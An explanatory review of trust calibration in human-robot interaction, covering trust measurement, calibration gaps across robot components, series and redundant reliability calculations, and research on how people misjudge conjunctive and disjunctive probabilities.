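# Trust calibration in human-robot interaction with multi-component safety-critical systems

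## What is calibrated trust, and what counts as a multi-component system?

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a machine to what the machine can do. Specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have studied it since the 1980s, first for automated industrial plants and now also for robots, drones, aircraft and partly self-driving cars. Operators who trust a machine too much leave it alone when they should step in, and those who trust it too little do by hand what it would have done better. When the machine is safety-critical, meaning that its failure can injure or kill, either mistake can have serious consequences.

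A robot that searches a collapsed building might have six parts: cameras and a thermal sensor to look for people, localisation software to find its position on a map, a planner to pick the route, a gripper to lift debris, a radio link to send pictures and receive commands, and an alarm that sounds when onboard checks detect a fault. Each part fails in its own way and at its own rate. The thermal sensor fails to detect a person behind concrete, the localisation drifts in smoke, and the gripper drops about one block in three. The alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). One operator watches a screen outside and can take over at any moment, and many times an hour has to decide which of the six parts to let run without intervening.

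### Trust, reliance and reliability

People often don't distinguish these three in everyday speech. Reliability is a property of the machine. It is the probability that the whole machine, or a part of it, performs its function correctly under stated conditions. If the gripper holds 70 out of 100 blocks of a given size, its reliability on such blocks is 0.70, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

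Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and much later work has kept their definition. Trust is thus the operator's attitude, while reliance is the operator's behavior, such as letting the gripper take the block or sending a rescue team to the spot the sensor has marked.

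Earlier work had defined trust variously as a belief, an attitude, an intention and a behaviour. To sort out these definitions, Lee and See borrowed a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude. Reliance is a behaviour, so it does not always show how much an operator trusts a component. An operator can trust the gripper and still not use it because setting it up takes longer than driving round the block. Another can have serious doubts about the planner and leave it running because they are busy with a failing radio link.

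The definition also requires that the operator has something to lose. This matters when interpreting experiments, because a student paid a fixed fee to sort pictures with a computer's help risks very little.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that capability. They call trust that falls short of it "distrust", but "undertrust" is the safer word because some researchers now think distrust is a separate attitude and not just the low end of trust.

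Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose dust gets into the gripper and its success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.60, while the operator's estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Resolution is poor because capability fell by 0.35 and trust by only 0.05. The operator slightly undertrusted the gripper at first and now overtrusts it by 0.25, even though trust fell the whole time. Good resolution doesn't guarantee good calibration. An operator whose estimate is always 0.20 too high tracks every change in capability but always overtrusts the gripper.

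Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular parts of a machine or particular times. When functional specificity is high, an operator's trust reflects the capability of individual functions, sub-functions and modes, whereas low functional specificity means having one attitude towards the entire machine. Temporal specificity is high when trust changes with capability over time, as when an operator trusts the localisation in a clear stairwell but stops trusting it once smoke fills the corridor.

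Low functional specificity does no harm when a machine has one job, because there is only one thing to trust, but it becomes the main problem when a robot has six parts. The operator's decisions are almost always about a particular lift, route or blank patch on the thermal image, rather than about the robot as a whole. A single level of trust in the whole robot will be too high for its worst part and too low for its best, however accurate the overall estimate is. Changing conditions make this worse because they affect the parts differently. Smoke blinds the cameras but doesn't affect the gripper, and steel beams weaken the radio link but don't affect the planner.

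### What goes wrong: misuse, disuse and abuse

Misuse and disuse, the standard terms for bad outcomes, come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). The paper defines "use" as the operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and they say false alarms commonly cause it. They argue that designers often set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the fault is.

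For example, suppose a robot runs 1,000 checks on a mission and a real fault is present in 10 of them. An alarm that catches 9 of the 10 faults and sounds wrongly on 5% of the healthy checks will produce about 50 false alarms. About 85% of its alarms are then false, so it would not be unreasonable for an operator to start ignoring it.

Abuse differs from misuse and disuse because designers and managers commit it, not operators. They do so when they automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on the people involved, so the operator does only what remains. For example, a firm might automate the driving and the searching, and leave a person to watch a screen for hours in case either fails. Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can itself cause misuse and disuse, so an operator's overtrust may stem from earlier design decisions.

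Overtrust and undertrust are attitudes that correspond only loosely to the behaviours of misuse and disuse. Even trust in a single part can have two sides. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, separate what people do when an alarm sounds (compliance) from what they do when it is silent (reliance, in a narrower sense than usual). More false alarms reduce compliance, the "cry wolf" effect, and more misses reduce reliance. They judge that the data tend to support this. Our operator could sensibly hurry to respond to every alarm and still not take silence as proof that all is well.

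Some of an operator's trust exists before the robot has moved. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) discusses a three-layer model of trust by Hoff and Bashir, who reviewed 127 studies, according to Sheridan's *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019). Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as the risk and how busy the operator is. Learned trust comes from what the operator knows about the particular machine, by reputation or experience. Dispositional trust matters most at the start and less as the operator gains experience. Only the learned layer draws on the robot's own record, so most calibration has to happen in that layer.

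### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists thirty ways to measure it, based on questionnaires, behaviour or physiology.

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust. The most popular published one is the Trust in Automation Scale, a twelve-item checklist by Jian and colleagues (2000). Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust and found that 16 used it. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that its scores lean positive and that it is less sensitive than some alternatives. According to McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, theirs was the first comprehensive psychometric validation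 of the scale. Even more studies use scales that the researchers made up themselves, often a single question such as "how much do you trust the system?"

All of these questionnaires either interrupt the work or come after it, when the operator's memory of events has already changed. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, adds that people report more trust in imagined situations than they show when there is real risk. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, criticizes much research for still measuring trust with a single global self-report. For a robot with many parts, such a score cannot show whether the operator trusts the gripper and the radio link differently. To find that out, researchers have to ask about each part separately. Asking about six parts every five minutes for an hour would require 72 answers from an operator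 who is also searching for survivors.

Behavioural measures don't interrupt the operator. Rezaei Khavas sorts them into how often people take over from the robot, whether they choose it for the next task, whether they follow its advice, and how their behaviour changes around it. Kohn and colleagues add verification, meaning how often people double-check. Researchers can record most of these measures separately for each component. But behaviour has causes other than trust. An overloaded operator may rely on a machine because they have no alternative, and one who is very confident in their own driving may take over from a planner they trust. Speed is also ambiguous, because a quick decision to accept a recommendation and a slow reaction to a machine's failure both count as signs of trust. Kohn and colleagues therefore recommend pairing behavioural measures with self-reports, although the two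 often disagree, which also complicates the question of whether calibration improves safety.

Physiological measures include eye movements, sweating, heart rate and brain activity. Eye tracking seems the most useful for a machine with many parts. People tend to look less often at automation they trust, and if the display shows each part in a separate area, researchers can count the glances at each one. But a long look may just mean that the picture is hard to read. Sweating and heart rate respond to stress in general, including stress caused by the burning building. Kohn and colleagues advise against using either as the main measure, and they regard brain measures as mostly experimental.

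### The calibration gap

With a number for trust and a number for trustworthiness, calibration becomes a subtraction:

gap = trust − trustworthiness

A positive gap is overtrust and a negative one is undertrust. The neatest way to do this is to make both numbers probabilities. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) the first is the user's estimate of the robot's chance of success and the second is the true chance. Here is how that might look for the search robot, with invented figures and an operator who has a single opinion of the whole machine:

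| Component | Operator's estimate | Actual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.08 |
| Localisation | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Planning | 0.90 | 0.97 | −0.07 |
| Gripping | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Radio link | 0.90 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Fault alarm | 0.90 | 0.84 | +0.06 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

On average this operator is perfectly calibrated. They are also wrong about every single part, and dangerously wrong about the gripper. (The average is only bookkeeping. The chance that the whole robot completes a mission is a different quantity, and usually a lower one if every part has to work.)

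Real data are usually harder to interpret. Suppose the operator rates their trust in the gripper as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and its true success rate is 0.85. Dividing 6 by 7 gives 0.86, which is slight overtrust. Rescaling so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1 gives 0.83, which is undertrust. The questionnaire doesn't establish which conversion is right, so when the gap is small, even its sign can be an artefact of the conversion.

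Trustworthiness is no easier to measure than trust. Sheridan's list of what makes automation trustworthy includes usefulness, robustness and understandability as well as statistical reliability, and how much each one matters depends on the job. For the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor, reliability is almost all that matters. For a search robot, robustness to odd-shaped rubble might matter more than a success rate from the manufacturer's test hall, because that rate holds only for the blocks used there.

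In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) build the subtraction into a working chatbot for hiring, financial and legal questions. The details don't carry over to robots, but the difficulty of computing the gap does. At each step, their software computes the gap between estimated trust and estimated trustworthiness, and treats anything within a set threshold as calibrated. The trust estimate comes mostly from whether users accept the chatbot's output, with a small contribution from their own ratings. The trustworthiness estimate comes from an observer's judgements, not from measuring the quality of the answers. After 144 logged steps, they identified three places where the design fell short of its own requirements, and traced two of them to comparing two single numbers. The trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task at hand, and thresholds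 meant to be stricter for riskier tasks did not produce warnings that tracked risk. They concluded that the comparison should use the underlying evidence.

Most experiments don't compute the gap between trust and reliability. Wischnewski and colleagues found that the usual method is to give one group a more reliable machine than the other, then check that the first group trusts its machine more. This can show that people can tell the machines apart, but not that their trust is calibrated. If one group's trust in a 90% reliable aid is 95% and the other's trust in a 60% reliable aid is 80%, the group with the better aid trusts more, but both groups overtrust. Some studies instead work out the ideal behaviour. In one, people could check images for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate them to an aid, and for a given reliability the researchers could say that delegating 18 images was too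 many and 10 too few. This is better, but it measures reliance, and people also delegate because they are tired.

Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to identify overtrust from a questionnaire alone. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, they looked for cut-off scores using 711 people who had watched videos about police facial recognition and 227 who had watched one about paying by face. They treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust, which is a reasonable prompt to look closer. But complete trust can be accurate, for example in a radio link that never drops. Neither study measured how well the systems worked, so the scores can't show whether people trusted them too much.

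### What the operator counts as a component

The table of gaps has six rows because an engineer would divide the system into six components, but the operator may not see six separate things. Lee and See say that trust can focus on different levels of detail, from the whole system down through functions and sub-functions to a single mode. They cite research on trust between people in which general and specific trust had no reliable relation. An operator's trust in the robot may therefore reveal little about their trust in its gripper. Much of the measurement literature avoids this issue. Kohn and colleagues, for example, restrict their review to single pieces of automation, or to automation that people view "as a collective", and refer readers elsewhere for the rest.

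An operator's mental model, meaning their understanding of what the machine's parts are and how they affect each other, can be coarser than the engineering diagram. Localisation might combine wheel sensors, a laser scanner and map-matching software, but the operator sees only a dot on a map. If the dot jumps, they cannot tell which of the three failed, so localisation is one component in their mental model. Similarly, a frozen video feed could mean a failed camera or a lost radio link, and without a signal-strength indicator the operator has no good way to tell which.

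The operator's mental model can also have more parts than the diagram. If the gripper has a gentle mode and a forceful one, and only the forceful one drops things, an experienced operator will treat them as two devices, though both use the same motor. The mental model can also be wrong about how components are connected. If the camera and the thermal sensor share a power supply, one fault can disable both, even though they seem to be independent checks on each other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a person watching the screen may not learn of the shared supply until it fails.

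A component can be defined as a part, an automated aid or a whole robot whose failures the operator could in principle judge separately from those of other components. A multi-component system has at least two. This definition excludes an individual transistor, which no operator could single out, but a drone in a fleet of five can count as a component, just as a gripper does. The number of components depends partly on the design of the display and on the operator's training. Lee and See suggest that high functional specificity may require information at each level of detail about how a part has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do.

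Whether operators judge components separately when they can is an empirical question. Some judge each component by its own record, which is component-specific trust. Others judge the system as one unit, which is system-wide trust, so a dropped block can lower their confidence in a radio link that has never failed. Researchers call this loss of confidence the pull-down effect. It isn't always a mistake, because if a gripper stops working when the power supply it shares with the camera is failing, the operator has good reason to trust the camera less.

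## How reliable is a system made of several parts, and how well do people judge it?

The six components in the table of gaps have an average reliability of 0.90, but the robot completes only about 61 missions in 100 if it needs all five parts other than the fault alarm. A mission can succeed without the alarm, so this estimate leaves it out and treats each of the other five figures as a part's chance of getting through one mission.

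### Parts in series

Parts are in series when the system needs every one of them to work. The term describes what the mission requires, not the wiring. If the parts fail independently, the reliability of the system is the product of their reliabilities:

R = R1 × R2 × … × Rn

Independence means that the failure of one part makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely.

Counting missions shows why the parts' reliabilities are multiplied. A robot with an improved gripper might have a reliability of 0.98 for sensing, 0.99 for localisation, 0.97 for planning, 0.95 for the gripper and 0.99 for the radio link. In 10,000 missions, sensing works in 9,800. Localisation works in 99% of those, leaving 9,702, and planning works in 97% of those, leaving 9,411. The gripper reduces the number to 8,940 and the radio link to 8,851, so the robot's reliability is about 0.885.

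The average of the five figures is 0.976. Someone who mistook that for the robot's reliability would expect 2.4 failures in 100 missions and get about 11.5. Adding the failure probabilities is a much better shortcut: 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.12. The sum is slightly too high because it counts a mission twice if two parts fail in it.

Real parts are rarely quite independent, but dependence has a limited effect here. If no two parts ever failed on the same mission, the robot's reliability would be 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. If the better parts failed only on missions in which the gripper also failed, the robot's reliability would equal the gripper's, 0.95. The robot's reliability must therefore lie between 0.88 and 0.95 whatever the dependence, and the average lies outside that range.

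Repeated use lowers reliability in the same way as adding parts. A gripper that holds 95% of blocks will handle ten blocks without dropping any only about 60% of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ is 0.599.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of astronauts reaching the moon and returning safely. This result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

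### Redundant parts and common causes

Parts are in parallel when any one of them is enough. The system fails only if they all fail, so it is the failure probabilities that multiply:

R = 1 − (1 − R1) × (1 − R2) × … × (1 − Rn)

Suppose the robot detects people with a camera and a thermal sensor, each with a reliability of 0.90, and either sensor is enough on its own. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of missions, so the pair has a reliability of 0.99.

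Now suppose that the two share a power supply, and that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from it. The calculation for this common-cause failure has four steps:

1. The power supply disables both sensors on 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 of missions.
2. Each sensor also fails for reasons of its own on the remaining 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.
3. Both fail separately on the same mission with probability 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081.
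4. The pair therefore fails with probability 0.01 + 0.0081 = 0.0181, and its reliability is about 0.982.

That is still much better than one sensor, but the pair now fails about 18 times in 1,000 missions instead of 10. With a third sensor on the same supply, the formula for independent sensors gives a reliability of 0.999, but the real figure is about 0.989. Adding more sensors can't raise it above 0.99, because the supply fails once in 100 missions and disables them all.

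Shared causes of failure do not reduce the reliability of parts in series. If the robot needed both sensors, the shared supply would raise its reliability slightly, from 0.81 to 0.818, because the sensors would more often fail on the same mission and fewer missions would be lost overall. An operator who wrongly assumes that failures are independent will therefore misjudge the reliability of backups most.

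### When the figures for the parts are wrong

In practice, engineers estimate component reliabilities from tests and operators estimate them from experience, and small errors grow when the estimates are combined. Suppose five parts in series each have a reliability of 0.95, and an operator estimates 0.97 for each. The operator is off by only 0.02 per part, but these estimates imply a system reliability of 0.86 when the true value is 0.77.

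*How Errors in Component Reliability Affect System Reliability* (Fishman, 1987) shows that component estimates that are right on average can still bias the estimate of system reliability. This happens when engineers test one type of part and use the same estimate for several copies of it, such as a robot's motors. Suppose a motor's true reliability is 0.90, and half of all test programmes would give an estimate of 0.80 and the other half 1.00. The estimates average 0.90. For two motors in series, however, the calculated reliability is either 0.64 or 1.00, which averages 0.82, while the true value is 0.81. With five motors, the average is 0.66 and the true value is 0.59.

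For redundant motors, the error is in the opposite direction. The calculated chance that both of two motors fail is either 0.04 or zero, which averages 0.02, while the true chance is 0.01. Test results would therefore make a chain of identical parts look more reliable than it is, and a set of backups look less reliable.

If k copies in series each have a true reliability of p, and the estimate comes from n tests, the overstatement as a fraction of the true value is approximately

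k(k − 1)(1 − p) / 2np

The bias grows roughly with the square of the number of copies. For five motors at 0.90 and 20 tests, it is between 5% and 6%. Fishman's remedy is to give each copy a different test result at random, see whether the system would have worked, and repeat this many times. This removes the bias because no result counts twice in the same trial, though the uncertainty from having few tests remains. An estimate for five different parts, each with its own independent tests, doesn't have this bias.

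### How people judge a chain of parts

An operator searching for survivors would estimate the system's reliability by intuition rather than multiply five decimals, so the size and direction of the error matter. Psychologists have studied such estimates for decades as judgements of conjunctions, which are events that happen only if several other events all happen.

The most basic law here is the conjunction rule: a conjunction can't be more probable than any of its parts, so the improved robot can't be more reliable than its gripper. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, found that both lay people and experts systematically break this rule in tasks ranging from medical prognosis to political forecasting. In their best-known example, many people think Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist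 than to be a bank teller. Stereotypes don't affect whether a gripper and a radio link both work, so experiments with marbles and spinners are closer to the robot's case.

The same two psychologists had earlier described an experiment in which people chose between two bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of winning the second bet was 0.48, the same as the chance that seven independent parts in series, each with a reliability of 0.90, all work. The first bet was therefore slightly better, but most people preferred the second.

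In Oregon, Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked for numbers. He recruited 210 people through a student newspaper and had each judge 12 sets of three independent events. Most of them saw three spinners, discs with a black sector and an arrow, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. The smallest group saw percentages instead. When all three events had the same chance, the average answers were:

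| Chance of each event | True chance of all three | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 0.125 | 0.002 | 0.08 |

Fischhoff cites two earlier studies with similar figures. Only 22% of Fischhoff's own respondents followed the conjunction rule in all 12 sets. Those who broke it no more than twice did much better, but their estimates for events with a probability of 0.002 still averaged 0.015. Estimates were about as high when 115 people were given a realistic story and judged the chance that a waste site would leak, that somebody would be exposed, and that the person would fall ill.

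Fischhoff also reversed the task. He asked people to colour sectors of three blank spinners black so that all three arrows would land in the black 25% of the time. On average they coloured about 38% of each disc, which would make all three arrows land in the black roughly 6% of the time. An engineer who set reliability targets for parts this way would build a machine that failed far more often than intended.

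People may overestimate the chance of several events all happening because they don't know how likely each event is. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested this by letting people learn about the single events first. In their first experiment, 29 students in Basel watched a computer draw 40 marbles from each of five boxes. The students then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, and of drawing particular kinds from two boxes at once. They then saw another 40 marbles per box and estimated again.

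The students learned the single boxes fairly well, overestimating their chances by an average of only 0.03 in the first round and 0.04 in the second. For pairs, they overestimated by 0.18 and then 0.17. Experience improved their ranking of the pairs, with the correlation between estimated and true chances rising from 0.41 to 0.62, but it barely reduced the overestimation, and about half of the estimates still broke the conjunction rule. If this carries over to machines, an operator could learn every part's record and still overtrust the whole system.

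### Averaging where one should multiply

Nilsson and colleagues think the fault lies in how people combine the two chances. In their configural weighted average model, people mix the two and give more weight to the lower one:

estimate = β × lower chance + (1 − β) × higher chance

The weight β lies between 0.5 and 1 and was fixed at 0.80 on the basis of earlier work. With the planner at 0.97 and the gripper at 0.95, the model gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.954, while multiplying the two chances gives 0.922. The model's figure is higher because a weighted average is never below the lower of the two chances, and the product of two chances below 1 always is. Since most of the weight is on the weaker part, people can still rank pairs sensibly while overestimating the reliability of nearly all of them.

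The model covers two events, so applying it to five parts requires an extra assumption. One simple version gives the weakest part a weight of 0.80 and splits the remaining 0.20 evenly among the other four. For the improved robot, this gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9825, or about 0.96. The table compares the number of failures each method predicts in 100 missions for this robot and for the original, whose gripper has a reliability of 0.70.

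| Method | Improved robot | Original robot |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (correct if independent) | 11.5 | 39.3 |
| Weighted average | 4.4 | 24.7 |
| Plain average | 2.4 | 8.8 |

An operator who judged this way would expect fewer than half as many failures as the improved robot has, even if they knew exactly how reliable every part was.

In the first experiment, the model predicted the answers of 14 of 19 students better than multiplication did in the first round, and 13 of 21 in the second, though the second-round difference was not statistically significant. These counts exclude people whose answers Nilsson and colleagues considered too inconsistent to analyse. A sizeable minority of the students seemed to multiply.

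Their second experiment tested whether people average because multiplying is too hard to do in their heads. Forty-one students learned about four boxes, with 100 draws from each in every round. About half later judged the pairs with their own estimates written on the boxes, while the others had to remember their estimates. This memory aid cut the average overestimate from 0.20 to 0.08 and raised the correlation with the true chances from 0.38 to 0.71. Violations of the conjunction rule fell from 58% to 41%, but that difference could have been due to chance.

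The average results combine two groups that responded differently to the aid. Students who multiplied got closer to the true chances with it. Those who averaged did so more consistently with the aid, and broke the conjunction rule more often than those without the aid. By the last round, 8 of the 20 students with the aid almost never broke the rule and 6 almost always did. The groups are small, but these results suggest that a screen listing the reliability of each part might help operators who already multiply and leave others just as wrong about the reliability of the whole system.

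Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, object to the averaging model. Because it puts the conjunction above its less likely part, random variation in the answers should still leave people breaking the conjunction rule at least half the time. For some conjunctions the observed rate is 10% or less. They propose that people in effect follow probability theory but sometimes misread their own memories. If P is the true chance and d the chance of misreading a memory, the average estimate in the basic version of their account is

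(1 − 2d) × P + d

This pulls every estimate towards 0.5. It explains why people overestimate unlikely conjunctions, but it predicts that they will underestimate a reliable machine, whereas averaging predicts that they will overestimate it. With d at 0.05, an operator would estimate the improved robot's reliability as about 0.85 instead of 0.885, and so would slightly undertrust it.

This dispute matters for machines, and the experiments don't settle it. Fischhoff's conjunctions all had a chance of 0.125 or less, a range in which both accounts predict overestimates. Nilsson and colleagues report the average error over all pairs, not the error for pairs as dependable as two good machine parts. They did find that the students who broke the rule most often were also the most consistent, which is hard to explain by random misreading. The bet on seven red marbles is also evidence against that explanation,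 since noise alone would leave its estimated chance just under 0.50 and give people no reason to prefer it. People are therefore more likely to overtrust a chain of good parts than to undertrust it, but there is little direct evidence for this.

### Judging whether at least one part works, or fails

To judge a redundant system, an operator must instead estimate the chance that at least one of several things happens, which psychologists call a disjunction. Operators make this kind of estimate when they ask whether at least one sensor will work, or whether at least one part of the robot will fail.

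In the early marble experiment, people could bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a chance of 0.52. Most preferred to bet on a single draw with a 0.50 chance of winning. Fischhoff's respondents underestimated the chance of at least one success by more. On average, they put the chance that at least one of 12 single spinners would stop in the black at 0.67, although their own estimates for the 12 spinners implied 0.996.

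Two errors can also cancel out. Fischhoff asked the same question about his 12 sets of three events, where the true answer was about 0.46. People had overestimated the chance of each set, so their own estimates implied an answer between 0.72 and 0.84, depending on the group. They then underestimated how the chances add up, so the groups' average answers were between 0.35 and 0.54.

The usual explanation is that people anchor on the probability of a single event and don't adjust far enough from it. They would then overestimate the chance that every event in a chain happens and underestimate the chance that at least one of several events does. An operator who did this would trust redundant sensors too little and underestimate the chance that something in the robot goes wrong.

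But the error on disjunctions can disappear, or reverse, when the same problem is described differently. Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, ran online experiments, most with 100 people for each version of the question. Some people imagined drawing 20 times from a jar with one red marble in 20, returning the marble each time. The chance of at least one red is 64%, and they estimated 42%. Others imagined pressing a button 20 times, with a 1 in 20 chance of a prize each time. The correct answer is the same, but their estimates were 19 points higher and not reliably different from it.

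When people chose between bets, they even overestimated their chances with the button. In one version, 71 of 100 people preferred 100 presses with a 1 in 100 chance each, which gives a 63% chance of winning at least once, to a single press with a 65% chance. Anchoring can't explain why people underestimate the chance with marbles but overestimate it with buttons when the calculation is the same. Yousif and Keil suggest that people picture the prizes as a supply that must eventually produce a win, unless something such as returning the marble reminds them that each try is independent.

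It is unclear which story a robot resembles. Someone watching a gripper lift its fiftieth block may feel that a drop is overdue, as with the button. Two different sensors scanning the same rubble are not much like either story. These experiments therefore give no firm prediction about whether operators overtrust or undertrust backups.

### Engineers, mechanics and fault trees

Most of this research tested people with no technical role, many of them students, on abstract events. None of the experiments above asked robot operators to estimate a machine's reliability from its parts. Operators may do better because they know their equipment and have a reason to care, or worse because they have other work to do at the same time and nobody gives them the component figures.

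Technical expertise doesn't guarantee good judgement of uncertainty. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. The study tested estimates of a single quantity, though, not of several combined.

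A study with car mechanics is closer to the operator's problem. It used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a system failure down to its possible causes. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough, as with parts in series. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur together, as when every redundant sensor has to fail.

The tree in this study showed why a car might not start. One group of students saw six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus one for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches missing. Every group estimated how many of 100 starting failures would come from each branch. Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 failures to "all other problems". For one of the shortened trees, this number should have risen to 46.8 to include the missing causes, but it only about doubled. People assigned most of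 the missing failures to the branches they could see. Slovic and colleagues report that mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the omissions.

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* and found that the main one was availability, meaning that causes missing from the diagram don't come to mind easily. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to added to the effect. In the original car study, reported in *Fault Trees*, a branch also seemed more important when the researchers split it in two.

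In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. A robot's status screen could have the same effect if it shows the camera and the thermal sensor but not the power supply they share.

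## How do operators learn how reliable a single machine is?

Operators learn how reliable a machine is by watching it work and occasionally fail, and from what they remember of their training or a sales brochure. They rarely get a table of component reliabilities. With a single machine, they don't have to multiply several reliabilities together, so errors in their estimates come either from having too little evidence or from the way people learn from it.

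### What a record without failures can show

Suppose the search robot's gripper has lifted 20 blocks and dropped none. It could still be a gripper that drops one block in 20, because such a gripper has a 36% chance of a clean run that long. A common convention is to rule out only those failure rates that would produce the clean record less than 5% of the time. With p as the failure rate and n as the number of trials, the limit is the p that solves

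(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n

For 20 lifts, this bound is 0.15 (the exact figure is 0.139), so an operator who has seen 20 perfect lifts can't rule out that the gripper drops one block in eight. After 3,000 lifts without a drop, the bound is 0.001.

An operator who runs three missions a week will complete about 3,000 in 20 years. A failure that could kill somebody should be far rarer than one in 1,000 missions. Over 3,000 missions, 74% of operators would never see a failure that happens once in 10,000 missions, and 99.7% would never see one that happens once in a million. Even a whole career without a failure therefore gives an operator little evidence of which rate applies to their machine, although one rate is 100 times the other.

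The calculation also holds only if all the trials are alike and the operator learns how each one turned out. Three thousand lifts of dry brick don't show how the gripper handles wet concrete, and a software update can make the old record irrelevant. Some failures also go unnoticed. If the thermal sensor misses somebody under the rubble and nobody digs there, the operator will count a failure as a success. Operators need engineering tests or pooled records from many machines to know how often rare failures happen.

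### How closely estimates follow the record

Psychologists study aids that fail often enough for people to learn from the failures. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*, had students classify ships on a display with advice from an automated aid. For each ship, a student gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the correct answer. The student also estimated the chance that the aid would be right about the next ship. The group ran three experiments on this task, two of them in that paper:

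| Experiment | Ships | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 90% or 60% for 40 ships, then 75% |
| Second | 160 | 75% throughout, or switching between 95% and 55% every 40 ships |
| Third | 160 | 90% for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% again |

Nobody warned the students about the changes. On average, their estimates moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged behind and never fully caught up. Their estimates depended heavily on whether the aid had been right about the last ship. A period of low reliability also lowered later estimates.

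People often underestimate aids that are good but imperfect, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), perhaps because they expect automation to be flawless and so take its errors too seriously. The size of this bias is hard to establish. In the ship task, for example, the slider for estimating the aid's reliability reset to 50% before every answer. If that drew answers towards the middle, it would make people seem to underestimate any aid that was right more than half the time.

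### The delta rule

The researchers later fitted competing learning models to the estimates of 240 students from the three experiments. One of these was the delta rule, in which people correct their estimate by a fixed fraction of their latest error:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If the old estimate is 0.80 and α is 0.10, a success raises the estimate to 0.82 and a failure lowers it to 0.72. The same rule applies to both outcomes, but the failure changes the estimate four times as much because 0 is four times as far from 0.80 as 1 is.

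This rule also gives older outcomes less weight. With α at 0.10, an outcome from ten trials earlier counts about a third as much as the latest one. After 100 trials, someone who weighted every outcome equally would hardly react to a single failure, while a delta-rule learner would react as strongly as to a failure early on.

The version that fitted best, the two-kernel delta rule, keeps two estimates of reliability that start at the same value, one updated slowly and the other quickly. In this model, people report the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case they report the fast one. Suppose both estimates start at 0.90, the learning rates are 0.05 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.25 (all invented figures). After one failure, the slow estimate is 0.86 and the fast one is 0.63. The gap is 0.23, so the person reports 0.86. After a second failure, the estimates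 are 0.81 and 0.44. The gap is now 0.37, so the person reports 0.44. One success then brings the gap back below the threshold, and the reported figure jumps to 0.82.

The two-kernel model can therefore produce both strong reactions to recent failures and a fairly stable long-run opinion, which was difficult with a single learning rate. When fit was summed over the students in each condition, the two-kernel model fitted best in seven of the eight conditions and second best in the other, where one unusual student determined the result.

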